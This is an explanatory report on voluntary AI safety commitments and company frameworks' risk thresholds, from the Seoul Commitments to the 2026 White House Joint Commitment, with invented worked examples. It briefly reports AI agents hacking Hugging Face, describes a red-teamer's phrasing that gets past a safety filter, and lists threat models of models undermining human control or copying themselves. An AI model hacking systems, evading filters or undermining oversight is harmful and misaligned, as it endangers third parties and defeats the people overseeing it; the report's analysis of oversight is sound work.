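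A developer that uses this method sets its thresholds, and the mitigations for each, in advance. When a model reaches a threshold, the developer notifies the relevant government authorities, adds the mitigations, assesses the remaining risk and notifies the authorities again before release. If the mitigations aren't ready, it should be prepared to pause development or release. The officials also recommended internal accountability and outside verification.

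They wanted thresholds precise enough that different observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had reached one. They doubted that tests alone could achieve this for every risk, because the science was too young, so they suggested adding expert forecasts and unexpected observations. They also suggested setting some thresholds deliberately low. Suppose that a developer's real worry is a model that can complete 60 percent of a set of difficult hacking tasks. It might require new safeguards at 40 percent, so that a model that improves faster than expected is less likely to pass 60 percent without them. (The numbers are invented.)

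This is more demanding than anything in the July commitments, but nobody promised to do it. The officials called the guide a "potential menu", said they were not mandating any combination of policies, and left companies to judge what applied to them. The guide is important for its vocabulary. It defines frontier AI in nearly the same way as the Seoul signatories later did, and it includes thresholds, residual risk and pausing. In May 2024 the Seoul Commitments turned part of this menu into promises, and the UK Government announced that the signatories had agreed, in extreme cases, not to develop or deploy models whose risks they couldn't sufficiently mitigate.

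### The New Delhi commitments of February 2026

At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, the Indian IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, presented the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Mint (2026) reported that leading frontier companies had adopted them but did not name the companies. It described two commitments. Before the next summit, participants are to publish statistics on how people use AI around the world, drawn from anonymised and aggregated data. They are also to test how well their systems work in a range of languages and cultural settings, and "aspire" to improve performance for users everywhere.

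Unlike most safety promises, the one on usage statistics has both a checkable action and a deadline. Keeping it takes little work, since a developer that sells access to a model presumably has the data already, and it doesn't directly address severe risks. The language promise has no deadline in Mint's account and lets participants choose which tools, benchmarks and systems to use, and neither promise requires a company to hold back a model.

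### Evaluators inside the companies

AI developers' promises focused on severe risk again in September 2026. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cited the attack in an essay on 12 September that called on the industry to slow the pace at which it makes models more capable. Alongside the essay, Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators permanent access to the company (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*).

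Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* summarises the three steps Amodei proposed. First, outside evaluators would get the same sort of access as employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on unchecked progress. Third, governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian states. The first step is the only one Anthropic promised to take on its own, which fits the logic of the prisoners' dilemma. A company that slows down alone may lose its market, whereas letting evaluators in when its rivals don't would lose it some privacy and perhaps some time.

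The evaluators are to check whether Anthropic follows its safety practices, report incidents, and examine during training whether a model is aligned, meaning it pursues the aims its developers intended. If several companies accepted such evaluators, each could find out sooner if a rival cheated.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that "we will do the same" and that details would follow soon, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said that he agreed with Amodei, which isn't a promise to do anything. (In November ten companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, also accepted some independent testing in the Paris Call, a declaration covered in BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.)

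Anthropic and OpenAI clearly made this pledge, and what they promised is fairly concrete, though the September reports give no start date for either company. The pledge is clearer than the earlier ones about whom the companies owe, because an evaluator with a desk in the building would know at once if someone took it away. Its value depends on who chooses the evaluators, whether the company can dismiss them, and whether they may report a problem to the public or only to the managers who caused it. The reports leave these terms open.

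### The White House Joint Commitment

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which Trump calls the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes its four duties at length. Each company is to:

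1. run internal controls that monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models in training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and ensure that the models don't hack other systems;
2. empower an internal team to make sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
3. work with an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work;
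4. designate an independent committee of its board to oversee all this and receive reports from the teams and auditors.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices.

Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* mentions a *New York Times* report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face attack. A board committee that hears directly from auditors might catch such a failure.

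But the auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. For example, if a developer intends its software to scan one in a hundred of its agents' actions for signs of hacking, an auditor who finds that it does so can report that the control works. The four duties don't require the auditor to judge whether one in a hundred is enough. They also set no thresholds, put no conditions on releasing a model and don't require the audit to be published.

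The accord also had no deadlines at first. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that members of Trump's AI task force met the companies on 3 December and set some. The companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. They also committed to having minimum internal standards for the controls by 31 January 2027. The White House used softer wording for the board committee, saying the companies "will aim to" convene it by the same date.

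The accord now has signatures, checkable acts and dates, so it passes three of the four tests fairly well. It still fails the fourth, which is whether anyone could demand performance. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls the deadlines binding but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one. Trump described the accord as "morally binding". He also told reporters that it's very hard for someone to come in and get into such complex models, although the accord asks companies to let an outside auditor do something close to that.

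### The Dumfries House Principles

The latest and vaguest of these texts is a set of ten principles for AI, which King Charles III launched at a Buckingham Palace reception on 4 December 2026. The principles are named after the Scottish house where he had gathered technology leaders in September. Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) reports that Nvidia, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and others helped to develop them. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that works on transatlantic relations, ran the discussions.

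According to the principles, AI should serve people and the environment and be "safe, honest and transparent by design". Another principle, quoted in The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026), is that developers and deployers should share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". A court could apply that principle if it appeared in a statute that defined "proportionate", but as it stands, no company has to take any specific action by a specific date.

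It isn't certain that the companies made a formal promise. LaCasse calls them signatories and cites the BBC. Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026), which also cites the BBC, says that the companies agreed to the principles but that none formally signed. Freedom Bunker is the weaker source, but it adds that royal officials pointed to the companies' attendance and help with drafting as signs of voluntary support. It would be strange to point to these if the companies had signed.

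The drafters wanted the principles to be a statement of human values against which people could judge their choices. They disclaimed any aim of prescribing a regulatory system, as IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026) reports. The principles are therefore not a failed commitment, and it would be a mistake to count them alongside the Joint Commitment as another safety pledge.

| Promise | Who made it | Subject | Deadline | Outside check |
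| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI; eight more in September 2023 | Red-teaming, public reports, security of weights, labels for AI-generated content, research | Immediate; some duties recur with each major release | Outside red-teamers test models, but nobody checks the promises as a whole |
| Policies for the Bletchley summit, October 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Each company's own safety policy | Before 1 November 2023 | Anyone can read them |
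| New Delhi commitments, February 2026 | Frontier companies that Mint doesn't name | Usage statistics; tests in many languages | Next summit for the statistics; none reported for the tests | None reported |
| Embedded evaluators, September 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI | Employee-like access for outsiders | None reported | The evaluators themselves |
| Joint Commitment, September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Internal controls, internal team, auditor, board committee | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | An auditor that each company hires |
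| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and others, perhaps without signing | Human control, honesty, fair sharing of benefits | None | None |

### Why companies sign

One explanation is that companies want shared norms that the law doesn't yet supply. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine took roughly this view of the White House commitments in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), writing that binding rules would take time and that the commitments gave "some measure of accountability" in the meantime. In *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, called them a valuable first step that must lead to binding regulation.

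In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that one company's practice can become a norm without any law. In passages that the blogger Zvi quotes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. Once a few recruits have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in that practice. Zvi likes the mechanism but suspects that some candidates praise the practice because they want the job, which would give rivals a false idea of how much it matters to recruits. His larger objection is that Anthropic's own standards are too low, so companies that raced to match them would still fall short.

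The less flattering explanation is that companies sign to avoid regulation. A politician who opposes regulation can point to a pledge as proof that the industry is dealing with the problem. The circumstances of the signing fit this explanation. Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" when they signed, and Duball describes the accord as a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump opposes and on which Congress is at an impasse. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, writes in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026) that the accord charts a path towards a standard of self-regulation. He considers it a positive step in many ways, but one that leaves questions unanswered.

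Yet some signatories have asked for laws. Amodei's second essay proposes principles for AI legislation, and the signatories wrote in the Joint Commitment that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time. A company that wanted only to prevent legislation would be unlikely to suggest this.

The motives can also combine. The Davis Wright Tremaine lawyers thought that the 2023 commitments might serve as a framework for later government action. A company that expects lawmakers to copy its pledge has a good reason to help write it, because it can then shape both the norm and the law into forms it can accept. Technical standards carry the same risk of capture.

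A company's response to a proposed law is better evidence of its motives than its statements when signing a voluntary commitment. If a developer has promised to hire an external auditor, it should have to change little to comply with a law that requires one, and the law would bind its competitors too. A developer that lobbies against such a law probably wants to remain free to drop the auditor, unless it can point to something else in the bill that it opposes. The federal record is less conclusive. In July 2023 the White House called its commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations. That October, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and his own accord with the companies is voluntary. The lack of a federal law could mean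 that the pledges worked as a substitute for one, or that Congress was unable to agree for unrelated reasons.

### Enforcing promises through consumer law

A voluntary promise may have legal consequences even without a law about AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, could take action against companies that mislead customers with their public promises. The FTC's founding statute forbids deceptive acts and practices in commerce, including deceptive claims that a company was not required to make. The agency generally has to show that a claim was likely to mislead reasonable customers and that it was material, meaning likely to affect their choices.

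If a developer announced in January that an independent auditor checks its safety controls, and sold its model to hospitals and banks on that basis without ever having hired one, this would look like a fairly ordinary deception case. If the developer had promised only to "prioritise safety", the FTC would have no false statement to cite. The features that make a promise a commitment, especially a checkable act and a date, would therefore also give the agency a case. The 2023 promise to publish a report on each major model might support one, but the Dumfries principles almost certainly wouldn't.

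Materiality could be harder to show. A bank may well choose a model because an auditor has checked that it doesn't hack other systems. Someone who pays for a chatbot to help with homework probably didn't choose it for its biological weapons tests, although those tests matter far more to everyone else. Consumer law protects customers from misleading claims, but most of the people a severe accident would hurt are not customers.

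The FTC would also have to choose to bring the case. Trump named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with misuse of frontier models, and Duball notes that he left out the FTC. A few days later he put the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, on his AI task force, but El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* found nothing in the early announcements that gave the task force a role in enforcing the pledge. The FTC doesn't need the task force to have that role, since its own power comes from the existing statute, but its chairman would be acting against companies the president had just praised for policing themselves.

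If companies came to fear the FTC, they would have a reason to keep their promises, but also a reason to make vaguer ones. A promise that a company "will have an independent committee meet by January 31" could turn out to be false, and changing "will" to "will aim to" removes most of the legal risk.

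## What the Frontier AI Safety Commitments say

The British and South Korean governments announced the Seoul Commitments on 21 May 2024. Their leaders chaired an online session that day, and ministers met in person in Seoul the next day, according to *The AI Seoul Summit*, a summary by the Washington think tank CSIS. The governments published the text, but only the companies make promises in it. The companies "undertake" to develop and deploy their frontier models responsibly, in line with eight numbered paragraphs.

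The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists sixteen signatories. Nine are American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Naver and Samsung Electronics are South Korean, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute are from the United Arab Emirates. Cohere is Canadian, Mistral AI is French and Zhipu.ai is Chinese. MLex (2025), a news service on regulation, reported that the British government added four companies to its list on 7 February 2025. Nvidia and Magic are American, and MiniMax and 01.ai are Chinese. That brought the total to twenty, and METR still counted twenty in December 2025.

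A signatory's nationality matters because three of the paragraphs give a role to each company's home government. Eleven of the twenty signatories are American and three are Chinese. None are British, although Britain did as much as anyone to bring the text about.

### The deadline and the list of best practices

The only duty with a deadline was for each company to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. This is a proper commitment, although several companies missed the deadline. Read literally, the deadline gave the four companies that joined late only a weekend to publish their frameworks.

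The companies promised to publish their frameworks to "demonstrate how they have achieved" responsible development. A framework can't quite do that, because it shows what rules a company has adopted but not whether the company follows them. The signatories also left the format of the frameworks open. *Emerging practices in frontier AI safety frameworks*, a later paper by Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson from the British AI Security Institute, collects advice on how to write one and sorts it into risk assessment, mitigation and governance.

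Before the numbered paragraphs, the companies also "affirm their commitment" to eight current best practices:

- red-teaming by insiders and outsiders for severe and new threats;
- working toward information sharing;
- protecting unreleased model weights against hackers and disloyal staff;
- rewarding outsiders who find and report vulnerabilities;
- helping users to recognise AI-generated audio and images;
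- reporting publicly what models can do, where they fail and which uses are appropriate;
- giving priority to research on the risks of frontier AI to society;
- building AI that helps with the world's greatest challenges.

These are essentially the White House commitments of July 2023, in the same order. The list added very little for companies that had signed those, but it extended the same promises to companies in Asia, Europe and the Middle East. The list has no deadline. The later promise to be transparent covers only paragraphs I to VI, so a company that stopped paying outsiders for bug reports would have no specific duty to disclose it.

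### The eight paragraphs

The signatories grouped the paragraphs under three outcomes. Paragraphs I to V cover managing risk, VI covers accountability inside the company, and VII and VIII cover transparency. The table paraphrases the copy in AGORA.

| Paragraph | What each company promises | What it can decide for itself |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I | To assess risks throughout a model's life, including before deployment | Whether to assess them before and during training as well |
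| II | To set thresholds for intolerable risk, monitor how close a model is to them, explain the choice and give examples | Where the thresholds lie |
| III | To describe how it will choose and apply mitigations, including security for unreleased weights | Which mitigations to use and how strong to make them |
| IV | To set out what it will do at a threshold, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it cannot keep below one | How sure it has to be |
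| V | To keep investing in all this, and to take account of best practice and international standards | How much to spend, and whether to follow a given standard |
| VI | To adhere to I–V, keep its internal governance under review, and assign roles and sufficient resources | How much is sufficient |
| VII | To be publicly transparent about I–VI and share further details with trusted actors | What is too risky or too commercially sensitive to publish |
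| VIII | To explain how outsiders help to assess its risks, its framework and its adherence to the framework | Whether outsiders help at all |

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments use the phrase "as appropriate" four times. One use qualifies assessment before and during training. The other three qualify the role of outsiders, when a company considers their test results, asks its home government about thresholds, or shares non-public information with them. The commitments do not specify who decides what is appropriate, so presumably each company decides for itself.

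Under paragraph I, a company should consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate", but it doesn't have to arrange any, so a company that never allows them has no results to consider. The list of best practices is firmer because it includes external red-teaming without that qualifier, though it doesn't specify which models or how often. Under paragraph VIII, a company must explain how, "if at all", outsiders are involved. It could fully answer by saying that they aren't, though that would be embarrassing to publish.

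### Thresholds and the promise to stop

Paragraph II requires companies to set thresholds but doesn't specify where. A company could decide that the biological risk from a model becomes intolerable only once the model can plan and carry out a pandemic without human help. It could satisfy the paragraph by explaining its reasoning and describing a specific scenario, even though its models might help many amateurs cause biological harm before reaching that point. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, an early post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this criticism. It says that where the thresholds lie and whether the mitigations suffice are "absolutely crucial", but concedes that it is hard to write commitments about either.

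The companies agreed that they should define thresholds with input from trusted actors and align them with relevant international agreements that their home governments have joined. But no agreement specifies how much help a model may give to a hacker or a poisoner. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) found that nobody had yet published an authoritative, universally accepted set of thresholds, even though ministers in Seoul had set a goal of identifying them.

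A closing note lets companies define thresholds by model capabilities, estimated risk, the safeguards in place, the deployment setting, or other factors. Two companies can therefore both comply even if their thresholds can't be compared. Yi Zeng, a Chinese AI researcher who welcomed the commitments in the British announcement, asked for "interoperable" thresholds, but the companies had not promised any. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) also questions whether capability thresholds, the most common kind, keep risk at an acceptable level.

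The note also requires that it "should be possible to assess" whether a model has breached a threshold. This is weaker than the standard in the 2023 British guide, which was that different observers with the same information should reach the same answer. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) reviews critics who think that company frameworks fail the stricter test. For example, observers could reasonably disagree about whether a model gives "meaningfully improved assistance" with a weapon, a phrase from OpenAI's 2023 framework. The requirement in paragraph II for specific examples may be more useful than the threshold itself, because a company will find it harder to reinterpret a described situation than a word like "meaningfully".

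Most of paragraphs I to V require a company to assess or document something, but paragraph IV ends with a prohibition. The companies commit, "in the extreme", "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if mitigations cannot keep its risks below the thresholds. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) calls this a strong pre-commitment that puts preventing emergencies ahead of commercial pressure. That seems generous, for three reasons.

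The phrase "in the extreme" could mean that a model with unmanageable risks is itself the extreme case, so the duty applies whenever mitigations fall short. It could also be an extra condition, which would let a company slightly exceed a threshold, call the situation less than extreme and continue. The first reading fits the grammar better, since the sentence already states a condition.

Another is the word "cannot". If a safeguard is possible but will take six months to build, then mitigations *can* keep the risk down, and the ban doesn't strictly apply. The sentence before the ban covers this case by requiring the company to have a process under which it continues only if it assesses that residual risks would stay below the thresholds. Yoshua Bengio seems to have read the promise this way when he welcomed it, since he wrote of halting models "until" companies can make them safe.

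Third, the company makes the assessment itself, so if it honestly but wrongly concludes that the risk is low, it has still met the commitment.

Paragraph VI also lacks the explicit promise that a reader would most expect. The companies promise to adhere to paragraphs I to V, under which they write down processes they "intend to follow", but they never explicitly promise to follow the framework they have published. Paragraph VIII implies that they will, since it mentions their "adherence to that framework", and a company that ignored its own framework could hardly claim to have acted in good faith.

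### An invented model near a threshold

Suppose a company called Larch is training a new model. (The company and its figures are invented.) Its framework treats the biological risk as intolerable if novices using the model, with whatever safeguards it has, pass a written planning test at a rate at least 15 percentage points higher than that of novices using only a search engine. Because the test includes any safeguards the model has, Larch can measure the model on the same scale before and after adding them.

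Larch starts with paragraph I, which requires it to assess the finished model before deploying it but lets it skip a test during training if it thinks the test inappropriate. Larch runs the test halfway through training and finds a gain of 5 points. When it tests the finished model, 15 of 50 novices (30 percent) pass with the model and 8 of 50 (16 percent) pass without it, a gain of 14 points.

Under paragraph II, Larch has to monitor how close this is to the threshold. It looks like one point, but the groups are small. The standard error of the difference is

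√(0.30 × 0.70 / 50 + 0.16 × 0.84 / 50) ≈ 0.083,

which gives a 95 percent confidence interval from about −2 to +30 points. The model may be useless to novices or it may be far above the threshold. Even with 500 people in each group and the same pass rates, the interval would run from about 9 to 19 points and the threshold would still lie inside it. The commitments contain no rule about margins of error. Larch could take the 14 at face value and release the model with no safeguards, since paragraph IV applies to risks that "meet or exceed" a threshold.

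But Larch has also hired outside testers, who know better ways to prompt the model. With their prompts, 18 of 50 novices pass, a gain of 20 points instead of the 14 Larch would have found without them.

The developer now applies the mitigations it described under paragraph III. It trains the model to refuse such requests, adds a filter and repeats the test. Eleven of 50 novices pass, so the gain falls to 6 percentage points. Bengio and colleagues report that frameworks commonly require testing both before and after mitigation.

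Then a red-teamer finds a way of phrasing requests that gets past the filter, and novices who know the trick gain 18 points. The residual risk under paragraph IV now depends on how many would-be attackers discover it. If a share *p* of them do, the average gain is

18*p* + 6(1 − *p*) = 6 + 12*p*,

which stays below 15 as long as *p* is less than three quarters. Larch guesses that one attacker in four will find the trick, arrives at 9 points and releases the model. Somebody could post the trick online the next morning, which would push the average towards 18. A more careful company with identical results might assume from the start that everyone will learn the trick, and hold the model back until it had a fix. If it found that no fix was possible, the promise not to deploy would apply. Both companies would have kept the Seoul Commitments, because paragraph IV depends on what each of them assesses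 the risk to be.

### What to share before and during training

Governments would have had more time to prepare for Larch's model if they had known it was coming. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, reads paragraphs I and VII together. In them, the companies promised to assess risks before and during training, as appropriate, and to be transparent about how they do it. He concludes that the companies could tell the public or their governments a good deal before training starts.

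Belfield sees several benefits in advance notice of powerful models. A government that first learns of a model from a company's blog post can only respond after the fact, and may overreact. With some warning, it can prepare its cyber defences and police, and outside testers can keep staff free for the month they are needed. Afterwards, anyone can compare the tests a company planned with the tests it ran. Belfield lists eight kinds of information and discusses the case for and against sharing each.

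| Information | What it is good for | Possible objection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start and end dates of training | Testers and security agencies can plan | Rivals could time their own releases to compete |
| Expected computing power used | Shows whether the model will cross a limit set in law | Gives away costs and likely performance |
| Description of the training data | Biological sequence data, for instance, points to biological abilities | Good data is a competitive advantage |
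| Expected capabilities, and whether they approach a threshold | Governments can prepare for new risks | Gives away likely performance |
| How the company will monitor the model during training | Reassures outsiders that it will notice surprises | Could point to security weaknesses |
| Location, owner, energy source and size of the computing cluster | Helps governments to protect it, and to know that nobody is training in secret | Could help attackers and give away costs |
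| Security measures | Governments can see where a company needs help | Full details would help attackers |
| Who will test the model, with what resources and for how long | Testers can prepare, and outsiders can judge how thorough the tests are | Little, since companies publish much of this later anyway |

Some of these facts are more useful together, because any one figure alone would be much easier to misstate. Researchers know fairly well how models improve with scale, so the computing power, amount of data and length of training should roughly match the expected capabilities. If a company forecast a model no better than its last one but had booked ten times the computing power, a government would have good reason to ask why.

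Belfield doesn't think sharing would be a burden, because a company must know all this before it starts such an expensive project. Where publication would increase risk, he suggests a company could state publicly that its security is adequate for its commitments and give the details only to its home government.

Belfield is less decisive about commercial secrets. Paragraph VII excuses a company from publishing sensitive commercial information only if the harm would be disproportionate to the benefit to society, and he rightly points out that this requires weighing the two. But for dates, computing power, data and expected capabilities, he lists the harms and benefits and leaves the weighing to others. In practice, the companies do the weighing, and they are likely to judge the harm disproportionate in many cases because they bear all the commercial harm of publication and receive only a little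 of the benefit.

Developers should still share with trusted actors, "as appropriate", the information they withhold from the public. An American developer could satisfy this by briefing American officials, and a Chinese developer by briefing Chinese officials, without either government learning anything about the other's companies.

### Hard cases

A developer may use a powerful model only inside the company, for instance to write the code for its successor. Paragraph I covers a model's whole life and the ban in paragraph IV covers development as well as deployment, although the Effective Altruism Forum post expressed regret that the signatories had included nothing on internal use. Once a model has finished training, the company is no longer developing it, so the ban applies to internal use only if that counts as deployment. The signatories didn't define the word. *AI Behind Closed Doors*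 (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than twenty American and European legal texts, both passed and proposed, and found that "deploy" could usually mean more than public or commercial release. If the companies meant the word in the same way, their promise covers internal use, but the text also allows the opposite reading. Outsiders would struggle to notice a breach in any case, because, as *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) observes, internal deployment doesn't produce the signs that let regulators see a public release.

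Other developers publish their model weights for anyone to download. Meta and the Technology Innovation Institute both stressed their support for open models in their statements for the British announcement. The commitments are reasonably clear about what a company should do before such a release. A risk assessment should take in "foreseeable use and misuse", and a company can easily foresee that somebody with the weights will strip out the safeguards. It should therefore count only the mitigations that would survive this. The commitments don't resolve what it should do if a problem emerges after the release. Under paragraph V, a company should find further mitigations if the old ones prove inadequate, but it can't apply them to copies on other people's computers. Larch, which sells access through its own servers, could switch its model off on the morning the trick appeared online, but a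 developer that had released the weights could not.

Suppose instead that Larch, having measured a gain of 20 points, raises its threshold from 15 to 25 and publishes an explanation. The commitments allow signatories to change their approaches if they give reasons in public, which Larch has done. But Paragraph IV refers to "pre-defined" thresholds, and one can argue that a threshold defined after the test result doesn't qualify. Larch would reply that it defined the new threshold before deciding on release. The commitments require Larch to disclose the change, but they don't say whether the new threshold can apply to the model that prompted it. Companies can set stricter rules for themselves. One framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* allows a change if public evidence shows that more capable models are safe, but requires board approval and input from outside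 advisers.

Finally, the commitments make no exception for a company whose rival has already released an equally dangerous model. Bengio and METR's founder Beth Barnes, who both welcomed the commitments, seem to have expected limits that hold whatever competitors do. But a company can write such an exception into its thresholds, because it may define them by any "relevant risk factors". The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes frameworks as especially valuable when a model creates heightened marginal risk, rather than being about as effective as existing tools. On that view, a second model that is no more dangerous than the first hardly needs a limit.

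This is sensible for a single release, but the increases can add up over several. Suppose every company allows a gain of up to 15 percentage points over the best model already available, and novices with a search engine pass Larch's test 16 percent of the time. A first model raises the rate to 30 percent, a second to 44 and a third to 58. Each adds 14 points, so no company has crossed its threshold or broken its promise, but novices now pass more than three times as often as they did with only a search engine.

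## How company frameworks define and apply risk thresholds

The Seoul signatories left each company to set its own thresholds, so anyone who wants to know the actual limits has to read the companies' frameworks. When METR first compared these frameworks in August 2024, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published detailed ones, but its December 2025 review covers twelve frameworks.

### What the twelve frameworks share

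METR lists nine recurring elements. Six frameworks contain all nine: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42.

| Element | Frameworks with it | Frameworks without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 | None |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
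| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Tests that draw out a model's full abilities | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | Cohere, Nvidia, xAI |
| Accountability | 12 | None |
| Revision of the framework | 12 | None |

METR records whether a framework includes an element, not how strict it is, but differences still appear. Every company promises some oversight and expects to revise its framework, which are easy commitments to make, while fewer explain when they would halt development or a release. Amazon and xAI give conditions for halting a release but not development, and Cohere gives neither.

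Companies usually derive thresholds from a threat model, which is a plausible way an AI model could lead to a catastrophe. The most common threat models are help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research, which could speed up the development of every other dangerous ability so much that safeguards aren't ready in time. Companies differ on which other threats they include. Google DeepMind adds large-scale manipulation and models that undermine human control. Magic adds models that copy themselves and fund themselves through cybercrime. Cohere's framework is mostly about malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs, so it barely overlaps with Google DeepMind's.

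### Capability, risk and compute thresholds

A capability threshold describes something a model can do, such as breaking into a well-defended network without human help. Testers can check this without knowing who might misuse the model.

A risk threshold limits expected harm, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. To apply one, a developer has to estimate how many people would try to misuse the model, how often they would succeed only because of its help, how much damage they would do, and how many of them the safeguards would stop.

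A compute threshold is a cutoff for the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers know this number before training starts, but it's only a rough guide to what the model will be able to do. Lawmakers mostly use compute thresholds to decide which developers a law covers.

### Illustration: one model, three verdicts

Suppose a developer has three rules (all the figures are invented). It tests any model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. If a model breaks into a simulated company network in at least half its attempts, the developer releases it only with a filter for hacking requests. The developer never releases a model that it expects to add more than $50 million a year to the damage from cybercrime.

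Its new model took 4 × 10²⁵ operations to train and breaks into the network in 60 percent of attempts. Analysts expect 1,000 criminal groups a year to try to use it. For each group, the model would raise the chance of a successful attack by 3 percentage points, and a successful attack costs its victim $5 million. The expected damage is therefore

1,000 × 0.03 × $5 million = $150 million a year.

The filter stops 60 percent of the groups, which leaves $60 million.

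| Kind of threshold | Measurement | Limit | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compute | 4 × 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations | No tests needed |
| Capability | 60 percent of attempts | 50 percent of attempts | Release with the filter |
| Risk | $60 million a year with the filter | $50 million a year | Hold back until the filter stops two thirds of the groups |

Risk thresholds are closest to what people care about, but they are also the easiest to get wrong. If only 800 criminal groups tried to use the model, the damage with the filter would be $48 million, and the developer could release the model. Nobody can predict the number of such groups to within 20 percent, so it makes sense that most companies prefer capability thresholds.

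An average also doesn't show how large the worst case is. A model with a one-in-twenty chance each year of causing a $1.2 billion blackout has the same expected damage, $60 million. California's SB 53, which METR quotes, defines a catastrophic risk by a *single incident* that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The blackout would count under this definition, but a thousand separate $5 million attacks would not.

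Company frameworks mix these types. Google DeepMind calls its limits "Critical Capability Levels", but its biological level depends on "additional expected harm at severe scale", which is closer to a risk threshold without a number. xAI's limit for release, as METR quotes it, is that a model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. This measures whether the model refuses, so a model with extensive knowledge of weapons can pass. Its limit for honesty is a dishonesty rate below one half on a test of whether models lie under pressure, so a model can pass while lying almost half the time on that test.

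### Biological weapons in four frameworks

The table compares how four frameworks treat a single hazard, which is where their differences are easiest to see. It uses the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and the versions of the other three that METR quotes. G42's framework is shorter than the others and is the only non-American one.

| Framework | What triggers a level | What follows |
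| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Known weapons: the model significantly helps people with a basic technical background. New weapons: it can replace scarce specialists, so that a well-funded team could cause harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse | Known weapons: keep existing filters, access controls and security at least as strong. New weapons: extend them to more uses and advise policymakers |
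| OpenAI, version 2 | High: the model gives novices meaningful help with known threats. Critical: it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a threat from start to finish without human intervention | High: no release until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. Critical: safeguards during development too |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | The model helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm at severe scale | Mitigations for the heightened risk |
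| G42 | The model enables someone with only introductory biology experience, or makes it easier to design much more damaging new weapons | Substantially enhanced safeguards |

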